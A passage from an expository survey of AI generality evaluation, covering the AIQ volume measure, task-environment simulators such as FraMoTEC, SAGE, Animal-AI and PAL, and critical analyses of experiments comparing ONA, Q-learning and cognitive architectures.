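Two later measures try to reward breadth more directly. The Versatility-Efficiency Index (2023) takes into account an agent's versatility, its performance, and the complexity of its environments. It applies to people as well as machines. Two of its parameters depend on the "AGI Pyramid", a proposed classification of all possible problems, with a role for the AGI Society. The index doesn't require choosing a reference machine, but people would have to agree on the classification instead.

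In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) measure breadth as a volume. Legg and Veness use the same abbreviation for their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The two measures use different formulas and tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

Pereyda and Holder place each test, which they call a domain, as a point in an imaginary space:

1. *Complexity* sets the point's distance from the origin. They train many randomly designed neural networks on the domain and find the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. The larger these networks have to be, the more complex the domain.
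2. *Dissimilarity* sets the directions of the points. They train a system on mixtures of two domains and compare its results with a straight line between its results on each domain alone. A larger gap means that the domains have less in common.
3. *Performance* scales the point. If an agent scores 0.6 out of 1 on a domain, its point moves to 60% of the full distance.

The agent's quotient is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all its points. With *n* domains in *n* independent directions, and points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this is

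AIQ = |det(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)| / *n*!

where det is the determinant, a standard way of calculating volume from coordinates. With more domains than directions, the calculation adds up several such pieces.

Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example are tested in two entirely dissimilar environments, each with a complexity of 1. Each agent's shape is then a right-angled triangle whose short sides are its two scores. A has an area of ½ × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and B has ½ × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12. Both have an average score of 0.55, but B has the larger area because its scores are more even. Doubling the complexity of one environment doubles both areas, so the ranking does not depend on the weights in this simple case. However, a score of zero in either environment reduces an agent's quotient to zero.

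Pereyda and Holder's first suite has six domains. Four are standard image-recognition datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). The other two involve balancing a pole on a moving cart, in two or three dimensions. Pereyda and Holder turned pole-balancing into a classification task by recording what a trained agent observed and did. The six domains cover only about two dimensions of the space. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that most of the domains are trivial for modern systems, and they leave language models to future work.

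They also compared five agents that balance the pole in three dimensions while objects bounce around the room. The agents have quite different designs:

- The baseline is a neural network trained by Q-learning, which gets no information about the objects.
- The Australian National University's agent adds a module that adjusts the baseline's actions when its performance drops.
- The Palo Alto Research Center's agent makes plans and repairs its model of the world when its predictions fail.
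- The University of Colorado's agent looks for statistically extreme events and changes how far it looks ahead.
- The University of Massachusetts's agent simulates the next move and re-estimates the physics when something changes.

The comparison used three altered versions of the task. One added wind, one sent objects towards the tip of the pole, and one introduced more objects over time. The outside teams did not know about the changes until after the evaluation. Each agent's score was *P*/(*P* + *P*ᵦ), where *P* is the agent's performance after it has had time to adapt and *P*ᵦ is the baseline's. An agent that matches the baseline gets 0.5.

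The baseline had the lowest average score but did not rank last on the quotient Pereyda and Holder calculated. They take this as a sign that some of the other systems may not generalise as well as expected.

The result may have a simpler geometric explanation. If the three versions point in independent directions, the volume is the product of the agent's three scores and a constant that is the same for every agent. The measured complexities and dissimilarities then have no effect on the ranking, which is the same as ranking by geometric mean. As with Fourati's measure, an agent with even results can rank above one with a higher average. Three variations on one balancing task are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about generality.

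In larger suites, where there are more domains than independent directions, complexity and dissimilarity can affect the ranking. Both measurements depend on the neural networks that Pereyda and Holder use to make them, as they acknowledge for dissimilarity. A domain that is hard for a neural network but easy for a logical reasoner would count as complex, and a different pool of systems could put the same domains in different places. The measurements also take a lot of computing time. The research used roughly 950,000 hours of it on domains that are mostly trivial for modern systems.

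## How is a simulator for comparing architectures built?

An agent's failures in Legg and Veness's random environments are hard to explain. Other researchers build task-environments from known parts, so they can change one part and see which agents the change affects.

In 2015, a year before their call for a task theory, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, set out what software for this purpose should offer. They were not proposing a benchmark, but a tool for building many benchmarks. It should meet three general requirements:

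1. *Construction.* Researchers can easily build task-environments, combine them, take them apart, enlarge them and adjust them, and can predict the effect of each change.
2. *Generation.* The software can produce new task-environments to a specification and make them harder as the agent improves.
3. *Analysis.* Researchers can work out how complex a task-environment is, how similar it is to another, and how much of it an agent can observe and control.

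A simulator that generates new tasks makes it harder for developers to build their own experience with the tasks into an architecture. If the tasks vary in known ways, researchers can also measure *transfer*, the use of knowledge gained on one task to learn or perform another.

Thórisson and colleagues also list eleven properties that the software should support:

| Property | What it covers |
|---|---|
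| Determinism | Whether chance affects events |
| Ergodicity | Whether the agent can return to earlier situations and undo its mistakes |
| Continuity | Whether quantities such as position and time change smoothly or in steps |
| Asynchronicity | Whether actions and events can happen at any moment, each at its own speed |
| Dynamism | How much changes while the agent does nothing |
| Observability | What the agent's sensors detect, how precisely and how often |
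| Controllability | What the agent's actions affect, how precisely and how quickly |
| Parallel causal chains | How many processes run at once and influence one another |
| Number of agents | Whether the agent is alone, with others or with a teacher |
| Periodicity | Whether events recur in cycles, such as day and night |
| Repeatability | Whether an experimenter can run exactly the same events again (always required) |

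An asynchronous simulator, in which events continue while the agent thinks, is especially important for comparing designs as different as Soar and NARS. In a board game, a slow reasoner loses nothing by thinking for an hour, because the game doesn't continue until it moves. Thórisson and Helgason argue that Soar cannot operate in real time, and that limitation should cause trouble only in an asynchronous world.

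How much of the environment an agent can observe determines whether it needs a memory. Whether the environment is continuous affects which agents can take part without help. For example, a learner that keeps a table of situations can't use an exact position until somebody divides the possible positions into ranges. A repeatable simulator makes comparisons fairer because every agent can face the same random events. MOSAIC, a platform for comparing reinforcement learners, language models and people side by side, uses shared random seeds for this purpose.

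### An agent looking for a goal

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an agent that must reach a goal on a flat grid. They describe the task-environment in 21 short lines, which cover:

- *Starting values.* The goal is at (3, 3) and the agent at (4, 10).
- *Dynamics.* The agent's new position is its old position plus its latest step: *a*ₓ(*t*) = *a*ₓ(*t* − *dt*) + *d*ₓ(*t*), where *dt* is the length of a time step. The same formula applies to *y*.
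- *Reward.* The agent gets 10 points when it is on the goal and −1 otherwise.
- *Ending.* The task ends when the reward is positive.
- *Observations.* The agent receives its own coordinates and the goal's.
- *Controls.* The agent sets *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ to −1, 0 or 1.

The starting values and dynamics describe the environment, the reward and ending define the task, and the observations and controls form the interface. Because the agent can move diagonally, the shortest route takes seven steps. The agent loses 6 points on the way and gains 10 at the end, for a total of 4. A simple Q-learner can master this version with practice. Thórisson and colleagues then show how to change one property at a time.

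An angle replaces the two controls to make movement continuous. The agent moves by *dt* × cos(angle) along one axis and *dt* × sin(angle) along the other, and it succeeds when it comes within a distance of 1 of the goal. It can't try every angle, so it has to generalise from the angles it has tried to similar ones. From the starting point, any heading within about 8 degrees of the best one works.

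The change can also affect the score regardless of the agent's ability. If the agent still loses a point at every time step, the best possible total depends on the length of the step. With steps of 1, a perfect agent again needs seven steps and scores 4. With steps of 0.1, it needs 61 and scores −50. To compare the two versions, a researcher also has to adjust the penalty.

To test prediction, the researcher can make the goal move from side to side, with *g*ₓ(*t*) = 4 + 3 sin(*t*). A good agent aims for where the goal will be. But an agent that starts at (4, 10) and heads straight down, ignoring the movement, also succeeds after about 6.1 units of time, because the goal completes a cycle every 6.3 units and is almost back where it began. The same straight path misses if the agent starts at (4, 8).

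A third change delays the agent's view of its own position by one step. This tests memory, because the agent must use its last move to work out where it is. On the original grid, an agent with no memory that always steps towards the goal from its apparent position can overshoot. After moving left into the goal's column, it still sees itself in the previous column and moves left again. From (4, 10) it still reaches the goal by chance after seven steps. From (4, 11) it circles the goal forever, while an agent that remembers its last move arrives in eight steps. Thórisson and colleagues also suggest showing the goal only at every second step. If the goal is moving, the agent must then estimate the goal's position when it is hidden.

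Whether a change tests the intended ability can depend on the starting position, so a researcher should run many generated versions of a task instead of one.

Thórisson and colleagues propose analyzing each task-environment by drawing it as a graph, with arrows showing which quantities affect which others and after what delay. A task may be easier if the observations, controls and reward are close together in the graph. They warn that a small change in a task-environment's description can have a large effect, which would make such an analysis unreliable. The two starting positions in the delayed task are an example, since the graph is the same for both.

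They had already described tasks about as complex as Pac-Man and Pong in this way. But the language was unfinished in 2015, and they still had to develop methods for automatic construction and analysis.

### FraMoTEC: tasks from building blocks

The following year, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, in *FraMoTEC*, presented a working prototype written in the programming language Python. The name stands for Framework for Modular Task-Environment Construction. Its designers use six kinds of building block:

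- *Objects* hold quantities such as a car's position, with a speed, a mass and friction.
- *Transitions* are rules of change. The framework supplies basic physics, and a designer can add rules, such as one that makes the car lighter as it burns fuel.
- *Motors* turn the power chosen by the agent into force.
- *Sensors* report the value of an object, with noise or rounding if the designer wants it.
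- *Systems* group other parts so that a designer can reuse them together.
- *Goals* specify a target value, a tolerance, time limits, and any other goals that the agent must achieve first.

In the simplest example, a car must cross a finish line. A designer can turn the race into a parking task by placing the goal between two points and adding a second goal of near-zero speed. The agent's body counts as part of the environment, so the framework evaluates only the controller, the part that makes decisions.

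To run a task, the experimenter has the framework advance the world by a short step, such as a quarter of a second. The experimenter's program then reads the sensors, passes the values to the agent, sends the agent's choice to the motors, and advances the world again. The program can calculate a reward for a reinforcement learner or leave it out for an agent that doesn't need one. This suits many kinds of agent, but the world stops while the agent computes its choice. Thorarensen and colleagues say that experimenters who want asynchronous timing must implement it themselves.

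FraMoTEC measures performance in time and energy, which mean the same thing for every agent. For a given task, it can calculate the least energy needed to finish in each possible time and plot an agent's attempts against that curve. In one version of the race, the agent has a 200-watt motor and is limited to 60 seconds and 5,000 joules. Running the motor at full power would use up the energy in 25 seconds, so the agent may have to use less power.

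Thorarensen and colleagues used a harder task to compare a reinforcement learner with a program written specially for that task. The agent had to move to the right position and then switch on a plotter, which locked it in place. The special program did much better and more consistently but never improved. The researchers coloured each attempt by when it took place, so the same graph could show both skill and learning.

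They also tested a hand-written controller on a task with 10 quantities to control and then on one with 20. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. They learned this only by running the larger task. Predicting the effect of such a change is one of the 2015 requirements, but they left it to future work. The prototype could generate variants only by choosing random values for objects and goals within ranges the designer had set, and the designer had to program any recurring cycles.

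### SAGE: one task, several interfaces

SAGE, the Simulator for Autonomy and Generality Evaluation, was presented in 2020. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* that existing platforms catered only for reinforcement learners and did little to show how changing a task's structure affects learning. SAGE lets researchers build and tune tasks, so they can change a single parameter and keep the rest constant.

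Eberding and colleagues used SAGE to compare ONA with four reinforcement learners at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The simulator advanced the world in steps of 0.02 seconds and divided each into 20 smaller steps to approximate smooth motion. The researchers could reverse the controls, choose when the reversal happened, and tell the agent whether the controls were reversed.

The physics was the same for all five learners, but the interface was not:

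| | Q-learner | Three neural-network learners | ONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole's angle | 12 equal ranges | Exact value | 4 unequal ranges |
| Pole's rotation speed, cart's position and cart's speed | 6 equal ranges each | Exact values | 4 unequal ranges each |
| Situations the agent can distinguish | 2,592 | No fixed number | 256 |
| Actions | Push left or right | Push left or right | Push left or right, or do nothing |
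| Numerical reward | Yes | Yes | No |

A designer who chooses such ranges gives the agent some knowledge of the task, as Eberding and colleagues acknowledge for the Q-learner. ONA's ranges are narrowest around the upright position, where small differences matter most. The Q-learner's ranges for the cart's speed are almost 7 metres per second wide, so on a track less than 5 metres long they give it little more than the cart's direction. A different choice of ranges might change how fast either agent learns, so SAGE controls the comparison between agents less tightly than the task itself.

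### PAGI World

*PAGI World*, from the RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, opened a simulator to almost any kind of agent some years earlier. PAGI stands for Psychometric Artificial General Intelligence. Agents exchange messages with the simulator over a standard network connection, so developers can write them in almost any programming language.

The simulated world is two-dimensional and has fluids, friction and sticky objects. Researchers can change gravity, place blocks of ice or lava, and build tasks on screen without writing code. The simulator runs in real time, so an experimenter could check whether long deliberation harms a Soar agent. However, someone still has to translate the output of the simulated eyes and skin for each kind of agent.

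### Tasks from animal research

The Animal-AI Environment uses tasks from animal psychology. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* that a good animal experiment has three features. The animal already has the basic abilities it needs, such as moving and recognising shapes. It can't succeed without the skill being tested. The experimenter has removed or controlled for anything else that could explain the result, such as a smell that leads a rat through a maze.

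The simulator applies this approach to an agent in a walled, three-dimensional arena. The agent can turn and move forwards or backwards, and it earns rewards by touching balls that represent food. Researchers use a text file to place walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. They can also set the time limit, randomize the objects' positions, and turn off the lights, which replaces the agent's view with a blank image.

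*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which adds buttons, food dispensers, signs, and food whose value changes over time. An experimenter can also freeze the agent at the start to test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The frozen agent watches food drop behind a wall, and then has to find it once it can move.

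Researchers can give the agent either a camera, which produces an image of between 4 × 4 and 512 × 512 pixels, or simulated rays, each of which returns the type and distance of the object it hits. Agents learn faster from rays than from images, and the rays' output would probably be easier to translate into Narsese. But rays also identify objects for the agent, so giving one agent rays and another a camera means testing them on different problems.

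Unlike animals, artificial agents start without basic abilities, so Beyret and colleagues provide a playground where agents can learn to steer and push things before the test. For the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition, they did not restrict training but kept the test tasks secret until the end. Many reinforcement-learning experiments train an agent on hundreds of mazes and test it on similar ones, but an animal psychologist would usually want to see how the agent behaves in its first maze of a given type.

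Voudouris and colleagues count 900 tasks in the original set of tests, more than 12,000 on object permanence, and over 260,000 basic exercises. People can play the same tasks with a keyboard, so researchers can compare humans and machines directly.

### Crafting a pogo stick in Minecraft

*Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, by Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023), uses a much richer world, a modified version of the video game Minecraft with more than 5,000 additional materials and items. An agent sends text commands such as "move", "craft" and "trade". It can request a screenshot or a symbolic description of the terrain, objects and other characters.

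In one task, the agent must craft a pogo stick. It chops down trees, makes planks, sticks and a tree tap, collects rubber, and combines the parts. Goss and colleagues built a planning agent that does this without training, using a hand-written description of the world's rules. In another task, an agent finds an object in a building with four rooms and carries it to a target. For this task, they trained two neural networks on screenshots, one to find the object and one to find the target. The agent succeeded in about 94% of tests in layouts it had not seen during training.

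These trials show that very different agents can use PAL, but they don't show which design is better, because each agent did only one of the tasks. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in what the agents perceive, since the symbolic description covers the whole map, while a screenshot shows only the view from where the agent stands. PAL also lets agents that can't navigate teleport. The penalty for teleporting ten blocks is ten times the penalty for walking one, which accounts for the distance but not for the difficulty of finding the way.

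Processing images also takes time. Goss and colleagues' computer ran about 550 game steps per second without screenshots and 73 with them in the default format. If two agents train for the same number of hours, the one that relies on screenshots may therefore get far less practice.

PAL comes with 547 scenarios based on the two tasks. Some add rooms, traders, rivals, traps or locked doors. Goss and colleagues developed the two tasks for SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme that funded research on agents that can cope with unexpected changes.

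### A world with its own laws

In all these simulators, developers can use what they know about the real world to prepare an agent. Xu and Ren designed the Artificial Open World to prevent this. Its generator would create two kinds of entity, positive and negative, and randomly choose the laws governing how they affect one another. For example, a law could be an equation of motion with random coefficients. Groups of entities would form larger wholes with their own laws. The laws for the smallest parts would stay fixed while those at higher levels kept changing, much as the weather changes although the physics of air molecules does not.

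The agent would sense this world at limited resolution and act by moving its body. In each problem, it would have to find actions that lead from the present state to a target state. It would score lower the more observations and time it needed. Xu and Ren would plot how fast the agent gains points, and measure how quickly the curve rises, how high it gets, and how far it drops when the laws change.

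They give four criteria for such a world. It should be independent of ours, so that knowledge of our world doesn't necessarily help. It should come about in a similar way to ours, so that an agent that adapts to it can also adapt to reality. It should be open, with changing laws and new problems. It should also be easy to generate but hard to decipher, so that developers can't write a program that calculates its laws.

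The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the test, because an agent has to work out some of a world's laws to learn to act in it. Xu and Ren do not explain how to make the laws learnable for a general agent but not for a specialized program. Their second criterion is also untested, since nobody can tell from a design whether success in an artificial world would carry over to the real one. In such a world, a language model would lose most of the benefit of its training, which could make the test more useful for comparing learning methods than for finding the most capable agent.

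### Which simulators researchers can use

A comparison needs a simulator that still runs, so that other researchers can repeat the experiment and add new agents.

| Design | What a researcher can vary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Description language (2015) | Any variable, formula, delay, observation or control | Proposal with example tasks |
| FraMoTEC | Objects, physical rules, motors, sensors, goals, time and energy | Prototype with published code |
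| SAGE | Single parameters of a task, including sudden changes during learning | Built and used in experiments |
| PAGI World | Objects, gravity and tasks in two dimensions | Built, but no longer maintained by its original lab |
| Animal-AI | Objects, lighting, timing and the agent's senses | Maintained |
| PAL | Arena, goals, items, recipes and other characters | Built, with published code and scenarios |
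| Artificial Open World | The laws of cause and effect | Concept only in 2022 |

Animal-AI's developers have continued to update its software. Version 6.1.0 added a prototype scaffold for language models, and version 6.2.0 allows several agents in one arena. Of the 11 three-dimensional environments that Voudouris and colleagues compared, five were actively maintained, four were not, and the status of two was unclear.

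### A simple world or a rich one

The main choice in designing a simulator is how much to put in its world. In a simple world, a researcher can trace a failure to its cause. If an agent reaches the goal on the original grid but fails when it receives its position late, the delay caused the failure. In one of PAL's harder pogo-stick scenarios, by contrast, the agent might fail because it got lost between rooms, misunderstood a trade, or lost a resource to a rival. The logs record every action, but a researcher still has to work out which problem caused the failure.

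A simple world, however, tests few abilities. The grid, for example, can't test whether an agent can trade or use tools. Rich worlds require more varied abilities, but Voudouris and colleagues point out that these worlds often need expensive hardware and large research teams.

Animal-AI's tasks look easy to a person, but an agent has to see and steer before it can show any reasoning. Beyret and colleagues contrast this with bsuite, a set of reinforcement-learning tasks kept simple so that each measures one ability more accurately. Having to see and steer makes failures in Animal-AI harder to interpret, but a researcher can add control tasks to help explain them. If an agent fetches food that stays in view but not food that drops behind a wall in the same place, poor steering is an unlikely explanation.

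Thórisson and colleagues hope to combine control with breadth by starting from a small task and making it more complex in recorded steps. A researcher could then find the step at which an agent begins to fail. If the changes interact, they also have to be tested in combination, because an agent may cope with a moving goal or delayed observation alone but not with both together. Even with two settings each, the ten properties other than repeatability, which is always required, give 1,024 combinations. At 30 runs per combination, each agent would need 30,720 runs, so experimenters have to select the few changes they expect to reveal the most.

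## What happened when different architectures faced the same simulated task?

Researchers who put several architectures into the same simulator have scored agents either on how well they do the task or on how closely their behaviour, including their mistakes, matches a person's. An agent that never makes a mistake could rank first on task performance and last on similarity to people. Halbrügge (2016), in *Towards the Evaluation of Cognitive Models using Anytime Intelligence Tests*, observes that AI systems are usually evaluated on performance and cognitive models on similarity to human behaviour.

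### Balancing a pole with reversed controls

Eberding and colleagues used SAGE to run a pole-balancing experiment, which is a comparison of the first kind. A trial ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of its track. The agent has mastered the task when it averages 195 steps per trial over 100 trials in a row. At 0.02 seconds per step, that is an average of 3.9 seconds with the pole up.

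The experiment uses an ABA design, which trains an agent in three phases. The controls work normally in phase A1. In phase B they are reversed, so the command "left" pushes the cart to the right. Phase A2 restores the original controls. Phase B tests how the agent copes with a sudden change, and A2 tests whether it still knows what it learned in A1. The physics stays the same throughout, so an agent that recognised the reversal could reuse everything it knew by swapping the two commands.

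The five learners were ONA, a Q-learner with a table of values, an actor-critic learner, a double deep Q-network and a policy-gradient learner. The double deep Q-network replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network and corrects a tendency to overestimate rewards. The policy-gradient learner directly adjusts how likely it is to choose each action.

The four reinforcement learners received a reward of 1 for every step within the limits and −1 when a trial failed. Eberding and colleagues switched the controls under three different conditions:

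| Condition | When the controls switch | Help for the agent | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | When the agent masters the current phase | None | All five |
| Signalled | When the agent masters the current phase | An extra input shows whether the controls are reversed | Double deep Q-network, actor-critic and ONA |
| Fixed length | After a set number of trials | None | Actor-critic only |

In the simple condition, the Q-learner, double deep Q-network and policy-gradient learner each had 30 runs. The actor-critic learner had 10 and ONA had 5.

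All five learners did much worse immediately after the first switch. The policy-gradient and actor-critic learners took longer to relearn the task than to learn it initially. In the fixed-length condition, the actor-critic learner had 250 trials in A1, then 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 in B, and 250 in A2. The longer it spent in B, the worse it did in A2. Eberding and colleagues concluded that such a learner first has to unlearn its old behaviour, so a short phase B leaves more of it intact.

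The signal helped the double deep Q-network, the actor-critic learner and ONA. With the signal added, the Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner failed to reach the success criterion. Eberding and colleagues suspect that unsuitable settings may have caused this.

### Did ONA remember what it had learned?

According to the paper's abstract, only ONA performed about as well in A2 as in A1. However, the discussion section reports that the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network met the success criterion sooner in B than in A1, and sooner still in A2.

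The two statements draw on different sets of graphs. One shows how long the learners kept the pole up in each trial, and the other shows how many trials each run needed to meet the criterion. In the simple condition, the controls switched only when a learner met the criterion, so every run that reached A2 had already averaged at least 195 steps in both A1 and B. The two Q-learning agents then did so again in A2. ONA's advantage must therefore lie elsewhere, most likely in how much it had retained at the second switch. A learner can drop the pole immediately after every switch and still recover faster each time.

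Both statements can be true if the first is about retaining knowledge and the second about relearning speed. These statements don't show which learner coped best, because Eberding and colleagues don't report how many trials ONA needed to succeed. They also write in the abstract that most learners did not regain their A1 level in phase B. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rule for switching, unless it includes runs that never finished the phase or refers to performance above the criterion.

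The faster relearning may also come mostly from less random behaviour rather than from knowledge. Both Q-learning agents began A1 by choosing every action at random, which cannot keep a pole balanced for long. The Q-learner multiplied its rate of random actions by 0.999 at each update until it reached 10%, and the double deep Q-network multiplied its rate by 0.99 until it reached 1%. If the agents updated their rates once per trial, this took about 2,300 trials for the first and 460 for the second. The experimenters did not reset either rate when the controls switched, so A1 included a long period of mostly random behaviour that B and A2 did not. A control group that started in phase B with the lower rates would show how much of the improvement came from this difference.

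A similar doubt applies to ONA's retention. In the simple condition, the time each learner spent in phase B depended on its speed. The actor-critic results show that a longer phase B can damage earlier knowledge more. If ONA mastered B quickly, it had less time to lose what it had learned in A1. Only a fixed-length test of all five learners could rule this out, but Eberding and colleagues ran that test on only one of them.

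Still, ONA's design offers a plausible reason for better retention. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new result, so after 22 contrary experiences less than 10% of the old estimate remains. ONA adds new evidence to the old. In simplified form, a rule that held in 95 of 100 cases and then failed 22 times would still have a frequency of 95/122, or 0.78. ONA could return to this rule when the original controls came back. By the same logic, a rule with a lot of evidence should change slowly, and a long phase B would build strong evidence for the opposite rule.

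### Unequal conditions in the pole experiment

Several differences between ONA and the other learners make the result harder to interpret:

- *Actions.* ONA could do nothing, while the others had to push left or right at every step. Doing nothing has the same effect whether or not the controls are reversed, so anything ONA learned about this action stayed true after each switch.
- *Inputs.* The learners received the same measurements at different levels of detail, from ONA's few hand-chosen ranges to exact values.
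- *Runs.* Eberding and colleagues justify ONA's five runs by its deterministic behaviour, but they also describe its early exploration as semi-random. If the random choices differed between runs, five is a small sample. If they didn't, the five runs amount to one run repeated.
- *Settings.* The researchers tuned each reinforcement learner until it could do the task reliably but did not search for the best settings. ONA has none of the learning and exploration rates they adjusted.

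Hammer, who developed ONA, also considers the unequal inputs a weakness in this comparison. The finding that ordinary reinforcement learners do badly when the controls are reversed is better supported, because it comes from four learners, three of them with 30 runs each.

Eberding and colleagues concluded that future agents should predict what will happen next, not only how much reward they will get, so that a failed prediction can alert them to a change. They also concluded that agents should recognise what a new situation has in common with the old one, and explore more when they meet something unfamiliar instead of exploring less over time.

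They expected AERA to do well because, when several of its well-supported models suddenly fail together, it treats this as a change of context. It stores the models separately and reloads them when the old context returns, so it should not have to relearn the original controls in A2. In 2021 this was a prediction from the design, and they planned to test AERA on a changing task next.

### ONA and Q-learning with the same inputs

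Hammer's own comparison removed some of the differences in the pole experiment. ONA and a Q-learner received exactly the same observations in each of three simulated worlds, and the Q-learner also got the option to do nothing. When ONA received an event telling it that it had reached its goal, the Q-learner received a reward of 1. Each agent had 10 runs of 10,000 steps per task, with the following average results at the end:

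| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a "stop" action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without it | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The tasks were much simpler than their names suggest. In Space Invaders, the agent learned only whether the enemy was to its left, to its right or straight ahead. It could move left, move right, shoot or do nothing. With three situations and four actions, the Q-learner's table needed only about a dozen entries.

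The two agents differed clearly in one version of Pong, where the "left" and "right" actions set the bat moving until the agent chose "stop". The agent's input showed where the ball was relative to the bat but not whether the bat was moving. When the ball was straight ahead, doing nothing worked only if the bat was still. The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", while ONA learned it in seven of its 10 runs. When Hammer removed the "stop" action, the gap almost disappeared, which supports the explanation that the hidden movement caused it.

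However, the Q-learner's settings may have made the problem worse. Hammer gave it a discount of 0.1, so each step of delay cut a reward's value to a tenth. It could also credit earlier actions for a later reward, but with these settings the credit fell to 8% after one step and 0.64% after two. By contrast, ONA looked for connections among its latest 20 events. The Q-learner might have done better with a longer memory, or if its input had included the bat's movement. Hammer reports only one group of settings for Pong, so the result shows that this Q-learner failed but is weaker evidence about Q-learning in general.

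On the grid robot task, Hammer writes that ONA led slightly at the start and the Q-learner led slightly at the end, but the table of end results shows ONA ahead by 91 to 87. The difference is small, and Hammer treats the two agents as comparable.

To make the comparison fair, Hammer also left out much of what distinguishes NARS. ONA ran without its general reasoning component, which handles relations between concepts and knowledge supplied by people, and it did not learn rules based on longer sequences of events. The goal stayed the same throughout each task, although one expected advantage of NARS is that it can use the same knowledge for a new goal. The experiments therefore show that a reasoner can learn simple behaviour about as well as a basic reinforcement learner, but they do not test the abilities for which someone would choose NARS.

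### Seven more tasks

*NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022) compared ONA with Q-learning on seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. The study was a course project at Stockholm University, where Hammer also worked.

In *cliff walking*, the agent crosses a small grid without stepping off a cliff along one edge. In *taxi*, it collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. In *Flappy Bird*, it flaps a bird's wings to steer it through gaps between pipes. In *frozen lake*, it crosses the ice while avoiding holes. This last task comes in two sizes, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, and each has a slippery version in which the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other.

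Each agent ran once on each task for 100,000 steps, with the same settings throughout. Q-learning did better on cliff walking, taxi and Flappy Bird. ONA did better on the frozen lake tasks, and only it solved the slippery versions. Beikmohammadi concludes that the two are comparable on average and that ONA is better when chance affects the outcome.

The agents' feedback suggests another explanation. The Q-learner received every reward, but ONA received only an event when it completed the task:

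| Task | Feedback to the Q-learner | Feedback to ONA | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −1 for each step, −100 for falling | Task completed | Q-learner |
| Taxi | −1 for most steps, −10 for a wrong pick-up or drop-off, +20 for a delivery | Task completed | Q-learner |
| Flappy Bird | +1 for each step alive | Task completed | Q-learner |
| Frozen lake, all four versions | +1 for reaching the goal | Task completed | ONA |

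The Q-learner won all three tasks in which it received more feedback than ONA, while ONA won all four in which both agents received feedback only for successes. In cliff walking, for example, ONA's only sign that falling was bad was being returned to the start. Flappy Bird has no obvious finish, since the game continues until the bird crashes. ONA also did better on the lakes that were not slippery, so chance cannot fully explain its success.

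The Q-learner's settings were a poor match for the lakes. With a learning rate of 0.7, its latest experience makes up 70% of each new estimate, so on slippery ice one unlucky slide can erase most of the value it had learned for a good move. It also cut back on exploration early, choosing a random action only about 6% of the time after 300 trials, and a trial can end in a hole after a few steps. The shortest route across the large lake takes 14 moves, so an agent that had not found it by then was unlikely to do so.

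Beikmohammadi acknowledges that other settings might have helped but argues that adjusting them for each task would defeat the purpose of testing generality. This is a reasonable argument for using the same settings throughout, and needing less tuning is an advantage for ONA. But a different choice of shared settings might have changed which agent won on the lakes.

In Flappy Bird, the Q-learner outperformed ONA despite having worse information. The game outputs the distance to the next pipe and the bird's height relative to the gap. ONA received both numbers, rounded. Beikmohammadi removed the signs and added the numbers to get a row in the Q-learner's table. At a distance of 138, heights of −4 and +4 both gave 142, so the Q-learner could not distinguish being above the gap from being below it. ONA could, but it had to learn about each pair of numbers as a separate event.

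With one run per task, luck could also have decided some of the results. The seven tasks are less varied than they sound, since four of them are versions of the same game.

### Air traffic control: the AMBR project

Researchers who use cognitive architectures to explain human thought want a program that does worse on the tasks people find hard and makes the same mistakes they do, not just one that scores well. The US Air Force Research Laboratory needed such programs to simulate people realistically in military training and planning.

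The Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project compared four architectures on a simplified air traffic control task. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) lists them as ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar, which combines Soar with the simulated senses and movements of another architecture, EPIC. Recent reviews had covered at least 24 such architectures, according to *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005), so the project tested only a small part of the field.

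The controller watches aircraft cross a radar screen and exchanges messages with pilots and four neighbouring controllers. The controller must take the right action for each aircraft at the right time, and delays add penalty points. Collisions are impossible because the aircraft pass at different altitudes. The task is difficult because the controller has to switch between jobs when new messages interrupt.

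Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, describe the first experiment. Sixteen people did the task at three levels of demand and with two displays. One display used only text messages to show what needed doing, while the other also changed the colour of the aircraft. The organisers compared the models' average results with the people's on performance, reaction time, and workload ratings from a standard questionnaire.

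People did worse, reacted more slowly and reported more effort with the text display, especially when demand was high. All four models showed the same pattern. Some were closer to the human averages on particular measures, but no architecture proved unable to do the task.

This agreement is limited evidence for the architectures, because the modellers had the human data before they built their models and could adjust a model until it matched. The pattern they had to reproduce was also fairly simple, since it was only that harder versions of a task lead to worse results. Many different mechanisms could produce that pattern, and Gluck and Young report that the four architectures handled multitasking in different ways.

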